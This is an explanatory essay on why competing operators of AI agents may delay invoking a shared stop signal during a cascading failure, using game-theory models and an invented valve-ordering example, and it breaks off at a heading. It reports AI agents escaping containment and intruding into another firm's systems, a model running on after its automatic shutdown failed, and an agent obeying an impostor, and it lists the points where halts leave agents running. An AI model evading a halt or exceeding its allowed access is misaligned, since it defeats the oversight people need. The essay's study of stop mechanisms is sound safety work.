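# Who halts first? Collective-action problems in using a shared stop signal among competing operators of AI agents

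## What is a shared stop signal, and who pays when it is used?

A shared stop signal is a message that pauses the AI agents of several firms at once, under rules that the firms accepted or an authority imposed in advance. It is meant to stop a failure that is spreading between firms faster than people can react. Every firm benefits if the signal comes in time, but the firm that sends it may lose trades, break contracts and be blamed if the alarm was false, so each has a reason to hope that another will act. Experience with AI agents is still limited, so much of what follows draws on theory and on industries with a longer history of halting operations, such as financial markets, power grids and transport.

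An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It repeatedly plans a step, carries it out by calling a tool or service, and reads the result before planning the next. The *operator* is the firm or person that runs such agents and is responsible for what they do.

When agents of different operators trade, a buyer's agent finds a supplier's agent, asks for a quote, settles quantity and delivery within limits its operator has set, and places an order that commits the operator. One standard for such dealings is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that an agent publishes a "card" with its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent sends it a task and tracks the task until it ends. The buyer learns nothing about the model, memory or plans of the supplier's agent.

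### An invented cascade

Five pump makers each use 1,000 valves a week and buy them from the same supplier, which makes 5,000 a week. The supplier's sales agent quotes a delivery time equal to the supplier's unfilled orders divided by its weekly output, so with 10,000 valves on order the quote is two weeks. Each pump maker's purchasing agent has a sensible instruction to keep enough valves in stock and on order to cover the quoted delivery time plus two weeks.

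The agent of a sixth firm, an occasional customer, confuses boxes with single valves and orders 10,000 too many. Unfilled orders rise to 20,000, and the quoted delivery time goes to four weeks. Each of the five purchasing agents now has two more weeks to cover, so it orders 2,000 extra valves, and the quote goes to six weeks. The agents respond the same way again, and every further round adds 10,000 valves and two weeks. If they check the quote once a minute, then ten minutes after the mistake the five pump makers have ordered 100,000 valves they do not need, and the quote is 24 weeks. None of their agents has disobeyed an instruction, and each firm's log shows a prudent response to lengthening delivery times.

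This is a *cascade*, a failure that spreads from one operator's agents to others because each reacts to the last. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a similar loop, also hypothetical, among shopping agents. One energy or insurance seller trims its price and a mass of agents switches to it. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all switch to the next cheapest. As a precedent, the study cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when conventional trading software contributed to a brief loss of about $1 trillion in the value of US shares. Reid and colleagues expect agents to extend the reach of such loops, which could spread from high-speed trading into ordinary commerce.

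### Leaving, asking and binding

Suppose an employee at one of the pump makers notices the problem after ten minutes and switches off her own firm's purchasing agent. This is *exit*, which means withdrawing only one's own agents while the others carry on. It keeps her firm from buying more valves but does not end the cascade, because the other four agents keep reacting to the quote and to one another. Each round is now four fifths the size of the one before, so the agents could still order almost 40,000 more valves and push the quote towards 32 weeks. Exit is also roughly all that existing law requires of an operator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that the European Union's AI Act obliges a firm using a high-risk system to suspend its own use in certain circumstances, but gives it no say in whether the system keeps running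 elsewhere.

She could also ask the others to stop, by telephone or with a notice that their agents can read. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard form for such a notice. A server adds a "halt" line to the output that a visiting agent is already reading, and an agent that follows the standard must then stop issuing commands, even if its task is unfinished. The notice works only if the agent complies. Coalitions of people also depend on voluntary cooperation. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

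A shared stop signal works without relying on firms' goodwill in the moment. Suppose all six firms trade through one marketplace, whose terms require it to refuse all new valve orders for thirty minutes after a valid signal from any member. Sending that signal is called *invoking* the stop. Because the marketplace enforces the stop, it binds even firms that have noticed nothing or would prefer to carry on, whether or not their agents cooperate.

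The word "valid" matters because an agent may obey an impostor. Perez reports a case in which a stranger took over an agent by adopting its owner's display name. At his request, the agent deleted its files, gave him administrative rights and shut itself down. If a stop signal is that easy to forge, a saboteur or an unscrupulous rival can close the market at will.

### Where a running agent can be halted

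In the valve market, the marketplace can block new orders because every order passes through it. Where orders don't all pass through one point, a halt has to act on the agents themselves, and an agent has no single off switch. Perez counts at least six places where a halt can be applied. A halt at any one of them leaves something running, and several firms control them.

| Where the halt acts | What it leaves untouched | Who usually controls it |
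|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already on their way may still take effect | Model provider |
| The agent's access to tools and services | The program may retry, or find another tool or route | Operator |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The program can start again on another server | Operator or cloud company |
| The servers that run the model | The program keeps running, with earlier calls to tools still open | Model provider |
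| The processors | Current export controls govern who may acquire chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

In the valve market, a model provider could stop answering one pump maker's agent, but the orders the agent had already sent would stand. The agent's operator could block its access to the supplier's ordering system, but the agent might then try email or another supplier. Shutting down the agent's program would leave the supplier's agent working through the orders it had received. Withdrawing the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it act for its operator, has a similar limit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling a key does not by itself deal with what other systems have already accepted under it, or with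 further work those systems have since started.

Control is divided because few operators own the whole chain. A typical operator rents its model from one company and may run its program on another's servers, while its agent acts on systems that belong to trading partners. Perez recounts an example from July 2026, when some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolation and 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

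A model provider can halt many operators' agents at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Withdrawing a model would be a crude way to stop a cascade, because it would cut off customers with no connection to the valve market and miss any pump maker whose agent runs on another provider's model.

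### Who gains and who pays

An end to the valve cascade is what economists call a public good: one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded. For example, a householder who pays for a street lamp also lights the pavement for neighbours who did not contribute. A halt to the cascade likewise protects all five pump makers, including those that did nothing to bring it about. *Free-riding* means benefiting from a halt while leaving its cost to someone else.

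Suppose, for illustration, that a halt saves each of the five pump makers $40,000 and costs the firm that invokes it $60,000. Together the firms save $200,000 at a cost of $60,000, but the firm that invokes the halt ends up $20,000 worse off than if it had let the cascade run. If invoking the halt costs $30,000 instead, the firm that does so ends up $10,000 better off, but it would be $40,000 better off if a competitor invoked it. Even a firm that would act if it were alone therefore has a reason to wait.

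That $60,000 or $30,000 is the *first-halter cost*, the loss that falls only on the operator who invokes the stop. It excludes the trade that everyone forgoes during the pause. Part of the cost is business the firm loses if it pauses its own agents before the signal takes effect. Another part is damages for breach of contract, because a rival that misses a delivery during the pause can say that the marketplace shut it out, while the firm that called for the pause can less easily blame someone else. The rest is blame for the pause and any claims from firms whose sales it interrupted.

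Blame is heaviest after a *false alarm*, a stop that an operator invokes in good faith when no cascade is under way. A correct alarm may look much the same afterwards. If the employee had acted in the second minute, the record would show only a small rise in valve orders and half an hour of lost trade, and she would have had to persuade her directors that far worse was coming. The supplier might not be grateful either, because its order book looks strong until the cancellations arrive.

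No one yet knows how large the legal part of this cost would be for AI agents. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption itself if it triggered a halt across shared systems. Perez reaches a similar view from a legal perspective, noting that several AI statutes require a capacity to stop but leave open who is liable when someone uses it wrongly.

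### Where a shared stop is possible in 2026

All six firms in the invented marketplace had accepted its rules, but many settings have no such rules. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least shared governance that binds any two of their agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It can pause them all on its own authority and bears all the resulting losses, so nobody can free-ride. The tier is narrower than it sounds because Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation. Two divisions of one company with separate budgets and managers could therefore have the valve problem between them.

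Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, which the participants may write together or a platform may set. A shared stop signal is feasible in this tier. The controls Reid and colleagues suggest for it include automatic responses that range from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. The shared framework would run these responses, since no participant can see the whole market or reach the others' agents.

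In *open environments*, agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, and nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown. An operator can only withdraw its own agents or ask others to stop theirs. When a failure spreads through systems that everyone uses, Reid and colleagues write, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone". They add that the components of a remedy are familiar from stock exchanges and computer security emergency teams, but that no standards body has brought the operators together to assemble them.

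Trade between agents of different firms is at an early stage. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found mostly internal assistants and narrow customer-service agents, with few deliberate links between agents. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Automated pricing is further along, and systems at major retailers adjust to competitors' live prices many times a day. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has also let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. A cascade among language-model agents of rival firms is a reasonable expectation, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

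The two best-known agent protocols also lack a stop that binds several firms. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed A2A since August 2026, lists only one stop among the protocol's operations, an instruction to cancel a single task. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls built into agent software, confirms that A2A has no "cancel all" and does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Ghumare adds that trying to cancel a completed task produces an error. In the valve market, the pump makers would therefore have to cancel their orders task by task, and could not use the protocol to cancel any that the supplier's agent had already marked as complete.

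The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which governs how an agent uses tools, gives even less assurance because, according to *Airlock*, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it. In both protocols, a cancellation is a request for one counterparty to stop one piece of work. This may not be true of payment schemes such as Mastercard's.

Developers could add a stop message to A2A through its extension mechanism, which allows new operations and task states. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) notes that none of the four official example extensions yet deals with governance. The message format would be easy to define, but operators would still have to agree on who may send the signal and what the receiving systems must do. Someone would also need the power to refuse service to a firm whose agents kept trading after the signal.

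## Why would an operator wait for someone else to halt?

An operator waits when it expects to do better by letting someone else act, which depends on how the stop works. In the valve market, one valid signal closed trading for everyone. A marketplace could instead require signals from several members before stopping trading. Where no marketplace can stop everyone, each operator can withdraw only its own agents and may lose business to its rivals. Sometimes the first firm to leave gets its money out, so nobody wants to wait. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are four different games. The analysis is theoretical, and the dollar figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

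### One call halts everyone

Suppose ten operators trade through a marketplace that stops all trading as soon as any one of them sends the signal. A cascade has begun, and each operator will lose $10 million if nobody halts it. An operator that sends the signal pays a first-halter cost of $1 million, while those that don't send it pay nothing. The cascade leaves no time to confer, so each operator has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

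| One operator's result | Someone else calls | Nobody else calls |
|---|---|---|
| It calls | Loses $1 million | Loses $1 million |
| It stays silent | Loses nothing | Loses $10 million |

This is the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which one player can save everyone by making a sacrifice, so each hopes another will do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) linked the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders at emergencies. A bystander does best to call for help only if nobody else will.

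The game has ten equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing only its own choice) where one operator calls and the other nine stay silent. Any of them would be ideal for the group, but ten similar firms can't tell which of them should call. According to Diekmann, there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can talk freely beforehand. Without such talk, the usual prediction is the equilibrium in which all ten call with the same probability. This doesn't require operators to choose at random, because rivals that can't see an operator's exact costs can only guess whether it will call.

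To find that probability, let *n* be the number of operators, *c* the first-halter cost, *b* the loss to each if nobody halts, and *q* the probability that any one operator stays silent. An operator that calls loses *c* for certain. One that stays silent loses *b* only if all *n* − 1 others are silent too, so its expected loss is *b* × *q*^(*n*−1). If calling were the cheaper option, everyone would call, and each would then wish it had left the job to the rest. If silence were cheaper, everyone would stay silent, and each would wish it had called. The two losses must therefore be equal:

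*b* × *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*, which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

Nobody halts the cascade when all *n* operators stay silent, which happens with probability

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

With *c* = $1 million and *b* = $10 million, the results are as follows.

| Operators | Each stays silent | Nobody halts | Expected loss, all operators together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | $2 million |
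| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | $5 million |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | $10 million |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% | $100 million |

As the number of operators grows, the chance that nobody halts approaches *c*/*b*, here 10%.

A halt becomes less likely as more operators are able to call one. Each operator will leave the choice to chance only if the probability that all the others stay silent is exactly 10%, the risk at which it is just worth paying $1 million to avoid losing $10 million. With two operators, each must therefore stay silent 10% of the time, so the chance that neither halts is 1%. With ten operators, each can stay silent 77% of the time, because the chance that all nine rivals do so is still 10%. The chance that nobody halts is then 77% of 10%, or about 8%. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the everyday example of a driver who passes a broken traffic light on a busy road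 and wonders whether to report it, knowing that hundreds of other drivers could.

The last column of the table shows a second cost. In equilibrium, calling and staying silent are equally good, so each operator expects to lose $1 million, the cost of calling. Ten operators together expect to lose $10 million, but if they had agreed in advance on one caller, ending the cascade would have cost only $1 million. Most of the $10 million comes from the 7.7% chance of disaster. The rest comes from duplicated calls, since on average 2.3 operators call and each pays.

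A marketplace needs only one signal, however, and might impose the cost on only one sender. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to act. In the running example, choosing one sender at random to bear the cost would sharply reduce the chance that nobody halts, to about 0.3% with two operators and 2% with ten.

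Lowering the cost of halting first also helps. If *c* fell to $500,000, ten operators would fail to halt the cascade 3.6% of the time instead of 7.7%. If *c* exceeds *b*, nobody calls a halt. This was the case in the valve market when a halt saved each pump maker $40,000 and cost the sender $60,000.

The formula assumes that operators know one another's costs and stakes, which rival firms rarely do. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, cite work on a version with private costs and benefits, where a larger group may be either more or less likely to succeed. So the 7.7% illustrates how waiting can arise among well-informed, similar firms but is not a forecast. The formula also assumes that each operator chooses only once, but real operators can watch the cascade grow and decide again a minute later.

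### When one operator has far more to lose

Suppose one of the ten is a large firm that stands to lose more than the others but would still pay $1 million to call. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, extended the calculation to unequal players and found that, paradoxically, if all of them gamble, the player with the most at stake stays silent more often than the rest. A firm with $12 million at risk, among nine with $10 million, would stay silent 91% of the time and the others 76%. This happens because each player's probability of calling has to keep the other players undecided. The large firm will gamble only if its rivals call a little more often than before, and they will keep gambling only if the large firm calls less often.

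Few people would expect firms to behave like this, and neither did Diekmann. He compared it to a drowning where two bystanders who cannot swim are each more likely to jump in than a third who can. He thought it more realistic that players who cannot communicate would settle on the outcome that stands out, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. The player with the most to lose or the lowest cost stands out, so everyone expects that player to act. In a two-player experiment with students in Mannheim, those whose cost was a fifth of their partner's volunteered 95% of the time, compared with the 50% predicted by the gambling equilibrium.

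If the large firm has enough more at risk than the others, the paradox disappears from the theory as well. Once it has more than about $13 million at risk, there is no equilibrium in which all ten firms gamble. If it has $100 million at risk, the only equilibrium in which the nine smaller firms use the same strategy is one where the large firm always calls and they never do.

A dominant operator can therefore solve the volunteer's dilemma by halting at its own expense, but I would not assume that the biggest firm will do this.

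A firm's willingness to call a halt depends on the ratio of *c* to *b*. A firm with ten times the exposure may also have ten times the trade to lose during a halt, and may attract larger claims afterwards, in which case it is no more willing to call than anyone else. Smaller firms also come to rely on the larger firm to call, so if its staff miss the cascade, nobody else is likely to act.

### Several operators must call

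A marketplace may not want a single member to be able to close it, since that member could be mistaken, malicious or an impostor. Under a *threshold rule*, the stop takes effect only when a set number of operators call for it. Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984) analysed the general problem, in which each person can make a fixed contribution and everyone benefits only if enough people contribute.

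Suppose at least three of the ten operators must call for a stop before it takes effect, and each caller pays $1 million either way. If three or more call, each caller loses $1 million and the silent operators lose nothing. If fewer than three call, the cascade continues. Each silent operator then loses $10 million, while each caller loses $11 million and has also drawn attention to itself.

An operator that expects no one else to call has a good reason to call under the one-call rule, but a good reason not to under the threshold rule, because one call achieves nothing there. Under the threshold rule, it is therefore an equilibrium for no operator to call, however large the losses.

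There may be better equilibria too. A call changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine operators also call. In general, if *k* calls are needed and each operator calls with probability *p*, Nöldeke and Peña give the chance that one operator's call is decisive as

C(*n*−1, *k*−1) × *p*^(*k*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*)

where C(*n*−1, *k*−1) is the number of ways to pick *k* − 1 callers from the other *n* − 1 operators. Operators are undecided when this chance equals *c*/*b*. For three calls out of ten, that happens at two values of *p*, about 7% and about 46%.

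The higher value gives the best outcome that operators can achieve if they all behave alike. The stop then fails 8.7% of the time, slightly more often than under the one-call rule, and nearly every failure leaves one or two callers stranded. The lower value is the point below which low expectations become self-fulfilling. If operators believe that each of their rivals is less than 7% likely to call, none of them finds it worth calling, so none does. A threshold of three therefore does little harm when operators expect one another to call, but it can disable the stop completely when they don't.

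Nöldeke and Peña prove that when a halt requires a fixed number of calls greater than one, the best equilibrium succeeds less often as the group grows. With three calls needed, the failure rate is 0.7% among four operators and 8.7% among ten, and it approaches 15% in very large groups. If the number of calls required rises in proportion to membership, then beyond some group size the only equilibrium in which all operators behave alike is one where nobody calls. If half the members must call, that size is about 65 operators at the costs used here.

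One remedy is to protect callers from losses when too few operators call. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunding contributions when too few people contribute raises the expected number of contributors. A marketplace could come close to a refund by keeping calls secret until the third arrives, so that nobody learns who called if too few others do. This would hardly change the best equilibrium in the example, but the first caller would have much less to fear, so operators would be less likely to get stuck in the equilibrium where nobody calls. Secrecy cannot restore trades that a caller lost by pausing its own agents early.

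Another remedy is a fixed reward divided among all who volunteer, which Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013) modelled in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*. Universal silence stops being stable once the reward exceeds one volunteer's cost, because a lone caller would collect all of it. In the example, the reward would have to be a little over $1 million.

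### Each operator can halt only its own agents

If nobody can stop the whole market, an operator can only exit, and rivals whose agents keep trading can take its customers. Suppose exiting costs an operator $3 million in lost business and reduces the cascade's damage to each of the ten operators by $1 million. An operator that exits is then $2 million worse off than if it had stayed, whatever the others do. So all ten stay and each loses $10 million, although each would have lost only $3 million if they had all exited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

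Suppose instead that the cascade does its full damage until every operator's agents have stopped trading. An operator that expects the other nine to stop will stop too, since it would rather lose $3 million than $10 million. If it expects even one rival to keep trading, it will keep trading too, since stopping would cost it $13 million and continuing would cost $10 million. This is a coordination problem, because each operator would stop if it expected all the others to stop.

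The remedy depends on which problem the operators face. In the coordination problem, a believable promise to stop is enough, because a firm that trusts its rivals' promises wants to keep its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by breaking its promise even when it trusts its rivals, so the group needs penalties or someone with the power to stop everyone. If the shared signal lets any one operator halt all of them, rivals can't keep trading while others stop, and the problem becomes a volunteer's dilemma, in which at least one operator has a reason to act.

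### "Racing to Ruin"

In the MIT working paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that want to stop together but not first. They write about companies developing AI, not operators whose agents trade. They begin with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady pace until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops first keeps earning from what it has built, but its profit falls as its rival advances, and the risk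 of disaster remains.

In the simplest version, the outcome depends on three rates. Further development raises a firm's own profits at rate *α*, the rival's development reduces them at rate *β*, and disaster strikes at rate *λ*. If *λ* is below *α*, a firm keeps developing whether or not its rival stops. Both firms would still gain from a joint stop if *λ* is above *α* − *β*, so they face a prisoner's dilemma when *λ* is between *α* − *β* and *α*. If *λ* is above *α*, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does, and the problem becomes one of coordination.

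If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, coordination succeeds. A firm left developing alone would stop immediately because the remaining gain would be too small to justify the risk. Its rival can foresee this and therefore loses nothing by stopping first.

Delay weakens that reasoning, because a firm that stops is exposed until its rival finds out. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, and this equilibrium exists only if the news takes 15 units or more. The threshold is so high because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing until disaster. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would still rather stop second, which leads to a waiting contest.

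Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may be of a type that never stops. When firms have too little confidence that the other is not this type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, the firms may both stop immediately or race forever. With high confidence, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster news does not always help firms that have such doubts. It makes stopping first less dangerous, but it also reduces what a firm loses by carrying on until it sees that its rival has stopped. In the same numerical example, if a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, cutting the average delay below 2.3 units of time eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

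Several of these assumptions fit operators of AI agents. An operator that exits can lose business to those that stay, and its rivals may not notice for some time, because an agent that has halted can look like one with nothing to buy. The rival that never stops need not be irrational, since it could be a firm whose staff have gone home and left its agents running. The result for instantly visible stops holds for any number of firms, but the results on delay and doubt cover only two. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh also let the risk grow with the number of firms still active, and again find a limit beyond which no firm continues if stops are visible at once. That version is closer to the valve market, where each exit made the next round of orders smaller.

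Two of the model's assumptions fit operators of AI agents badly. A cascade costs operators money but seldom destroys their whole industry, so they have less reason to stop than the firms in the model. Agents can also restart within minutes, so an operator loses less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the permanent stop and let two developers pause and resume at will. Of the two main patterns of behaviour in their model, racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low. Both are possible when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. The coordination problem therefore does not depend on stops being permanent. However, the risk in their model comes from how far technology has advanced beyond safety and can persist during a pause, whereas a halt to trading prevents new orders at once.

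### Leaving early pays

In some crises, a firm gains by leaving first. Suppose each of the ten operators has $10 million in a settlement fund run by the marketplace. The fund holds $50 million in cash and the rest in unfinished trades, which will bring in $60 million if they go ahead. If everyone stays, each operator receives $11 million. The cash is enough to repay five operators in full. If more than five try to withdraw, the trades collapse and anyone the fund has not yet repaid gets nothing.

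An operator that expects the others to stay does best by staying, because it gets $11 million instead of $10 million. If it expects them all to leave, it gets nothing by staying and has an even chance of recovering $10 million by leaving too. Operators can make either expectation come true by acting on it. This is a *run*, as in banking, where a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to.

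The problem here is that operators may withdraw their own money instead of halting together. Agents instructed to protect their operators' money could empty the fund before any employee heard of a problem. A shared stop that froze withdrawals would let the trades finish and leave the group with $110 million instead of $50 million. But someone would have to invoke it. If halting first cost $1 million, the operator that did so would end up with $10 million, the same amount it could get by being among the first five to withdraw.

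## How long would the waiting last, and when is it too long?

If operators can reconsider every second, one of them will probably halt the cascade eventually, but the damage they all suffer depends on how long that takes. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, a waiting game in which delay hurts every player and the first to give in bears a loss that the others avoid. According to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988), the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists have since applied it to price wars and bargaining. The delays calculated here are again theoretical. The times people need to carry out a halt are real, but they come from a single AI company.

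### The expected delay

In the earlier example of ten operators, any one of them can stop all trading at a first-halter cost *c* of $1 million. Until one does, each operator loses *L* = $10,000 a second.

An operator that waits one more second loses *L* for certain. In return, one of the other *n* − 1 operators may halt during that second, which saves it *c*. If each operator halts with a small probability *h* in any second, the chance that one of the others does so is about (*n* − 1)*h*, and the expected saving is (*n* − 1)*hc*. Where all operators behave alike, the loss and the saving must be equal, for the same reason as in the volunteer's dilemma:

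(*n* − 1)*hc* = *L*, which gives *h* = *L* / ((*n* − 1)*c*)

Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets out this condition for two players, and the same reasoning works for any number. Together the *n* operators halt at a rate of *nh* per second, and the average wait is one divided by that rate:

expected delay = (*n* − 1)*c* / (*nL*)

With the figures above, each operator has a one-in-900 chance of halting in any given second, and there is a one-in-90 chance that at least one of them does, so the average delay is 90 seconds. Half the time someone halts within 62 seconds, but one cascade in ten runs for more than 207 seconds.

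As in the volunteer's dilemma, each operator expects to lose $1 million and the group expects to lose $10 million. Here, $9 million of the group's loss is damage done during the wait, which an immediate halt would have prevented.

With two operators the average delay is 50 seconds, and with a hundred it is 99. The average never exceeds *c*/*L*, here 100 seconds, so a very large group waits only slightly longer than a group of ten. But more firms lose money during the wait, and the total damage comes to (*n* − 1)*c*, or $99 million for a hundred operators.

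The formula assumes that losses continue until someone halts, but in the earlier example each operator had only $10 million to lose. At $10,000 a second, that would be gone in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. In the last 100 seconds, halting would save an operator less than the $1 million it costs, so nobody would do it. This barely changes the average wait, because the chance that none of the ten operators halts in the first 900 seconds is about one in 22,000.

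### Faster cascades and slow people

Suppose the cascade runs a thousand times faster, so that each operator loses $10 million a second. The average strategic delay shrinks to 0.09 seconds, but the group still loses $9 million during it. The operators are in effect waiting for a certain amount of damage, on average $900,000 each, however long that takes.

The same is true of a cascade that accelerates. If each operator's losses start at $100 a second and double every 30 seconds, its total loss takes nearly four minutes to reach $900,000. Operators have the least reason to pay for a halt early on, when it would do the most good. In the first minute each operator loses only about $13,000, and the chance that anyone halts is 1.4%.

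People don't respond faster when a cascade spreads faster. Somebody has to notice the trouble, decide to act and carry out the halt, and there are few measurements of how long this takes with AI systems. One comes from an incident on 20 September 2026, when a research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

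In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a much faster system, a central tool that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the tool goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time spent noticing a problem and deciding to intervene, and they apply inside one firm, where no rival has to be informed or persuaded.

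| Loss per operator | Average strategic delay | Time until each has lost $10 million | Loss per operator during a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a second | 90 seconds | 1,000 seconds | $350,000 |
| $100,000 a second | 9 seconds | 100 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $1 million a second | 0.9 seconds | 10 seconds | $10 million |
| $10 million a second | 0.09 seconds | 1 second | $10 million |

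In the slowest of these cascades, free-riding wastes more time than the 35 seconds the halt itself takes. The average strategic delay falls to 35 seconds when losses run at about $26,000 a second. Above roughly $257,000 a second, no operator has any reason to invoke the stop, because even if staff notice and decide instantly, a 35-second halt saves an operator less than the $1 million it costs. With OpenAI's September timings, the stop would have come too late in every row, since even the slowest cascade would have ended before a person acknowledged the alert. Sharing the first-halter cost would shorten the strategic delay in proportion, but would not speed up the staff's response.

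An operator could let its agents invoke the stop without asking a person. This would remove the human delay, but agents might still wait for others to stop first. If they weighed costs and benefits as their operators do, they would wait 0.09 seconds on average in the fastest cascade, and the group would still lose $9 million to waiting.

### Damage that nobody can undo

So far, losses have grown in proportion to the wait. But some losses arrive all at once, for example when a bank releases a payment it cannot recall. Suppose this happens 60 seconds into the slow cascade and costs each operator a further $9 million.

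Until then the operators wait as before, and there is a 51% chance that the minute passes without a halt. Just before the payments go out, they face the volunteer's dilemma. Halting costs $1 million. If nobody halts, each loses $9 million on the payments and can expect to lose another $1 million in the waiting that follows. The stakes are the same as in the earlier example, in which ten operators all stayed silent 7.7% of the time. The payments therefore go out in about 4% of cascades.

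Each operator's expected loss is still $1 million, because it could have halted in the first second for that price. The deadline turns part of a moderate and fairly predictable loss into a rare and severe one. The result also depends on an operator halting at the last second, which works only if the stop takes effect at once. If a halt takes 35 seconds to take effect, the operators' last chance comes 25 seconds into the cascade, and the payments go out about 6% of the time. Nobody could stop a payment due in the first 35 seconds, even if they were willing to bear the cost.

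Damage to outsiders does not make the operators halt any sooner. If their customers together lose $50,000 a second, the average delay is still 90 seconds, and the customers lose $4.5 million. A delay can therefore be far too long for the customers even when every operator is behaving sensibly.

### When operators know only their own costs

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies a waiting game in which each player knows its own cost of doing the job but not anyone else's. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) describes the equilibrium as one in which the player with the lowest cost ends up doing the job. Each player's waiting time rises with its cost, so nobody has to choose a time at random. Levin compares the players to penguins waiting for one to jump into the water so the rest can see whether there are sharks.

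Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an operator's cost is at most *x*, and *f*(*x*) the corresponding density. Adapted to operators that lose *L* a second, Levin's formula for how quickly the waiting time *T* rises with the cost is

*T*′(*x*) = (*n* − 1) × *x* × *f*(*x*) / (*L* × (1 − *F*(*x*)))

The stop comes when the cheapest operator's time runs out. Averaging over all the costs that this operator might have gives a familiar expression:

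expected delay = (*n* − 1) / (*nL*) × the expected lowest cost in the group

Suppose costs are spread evenly between zero and $2 million, so the average is still $1 million. The lowest of ten such costs averages about $182,000, and the expected delay falls from 90 seconds to 16. If costs instead lie between $900,000 and $1.1 million, the expected delay is still 83 seconds, so keeping costs private does little by itself to shorten it. The delay is short when at least one operator can halt at low cost, but a group of similar firms trading under the same contracts may not include one.

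A threshold rule, under which a stop takes effect only after enough operators call for it, undoes much of the gain. Levin describes a professor who keeps everyone in a meeting until five people agree to join a committee, so those who volunteer early must wait with the rest. Likewise, an operator that has called for a stop keeps losing money until enough others call. In Levin's solution, each person chooses a time to volunteer based on his own cost and keeps to it, regardless of how many have already volunteered. With costs between zero and $2 million and a threshold of three calls out of ten, the average delay rises from 16 seconds to 89. The 89-second figure assumes the operators avoid the outcome in which nobody calls because nobody expects the others to.

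Similar firms may also behave differently. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that private information generally leaves a continuum of equilibria in which they do. One firm could then hold out longer than its costs justify simply because its rivals expect it to.

### When everyone knows who should act

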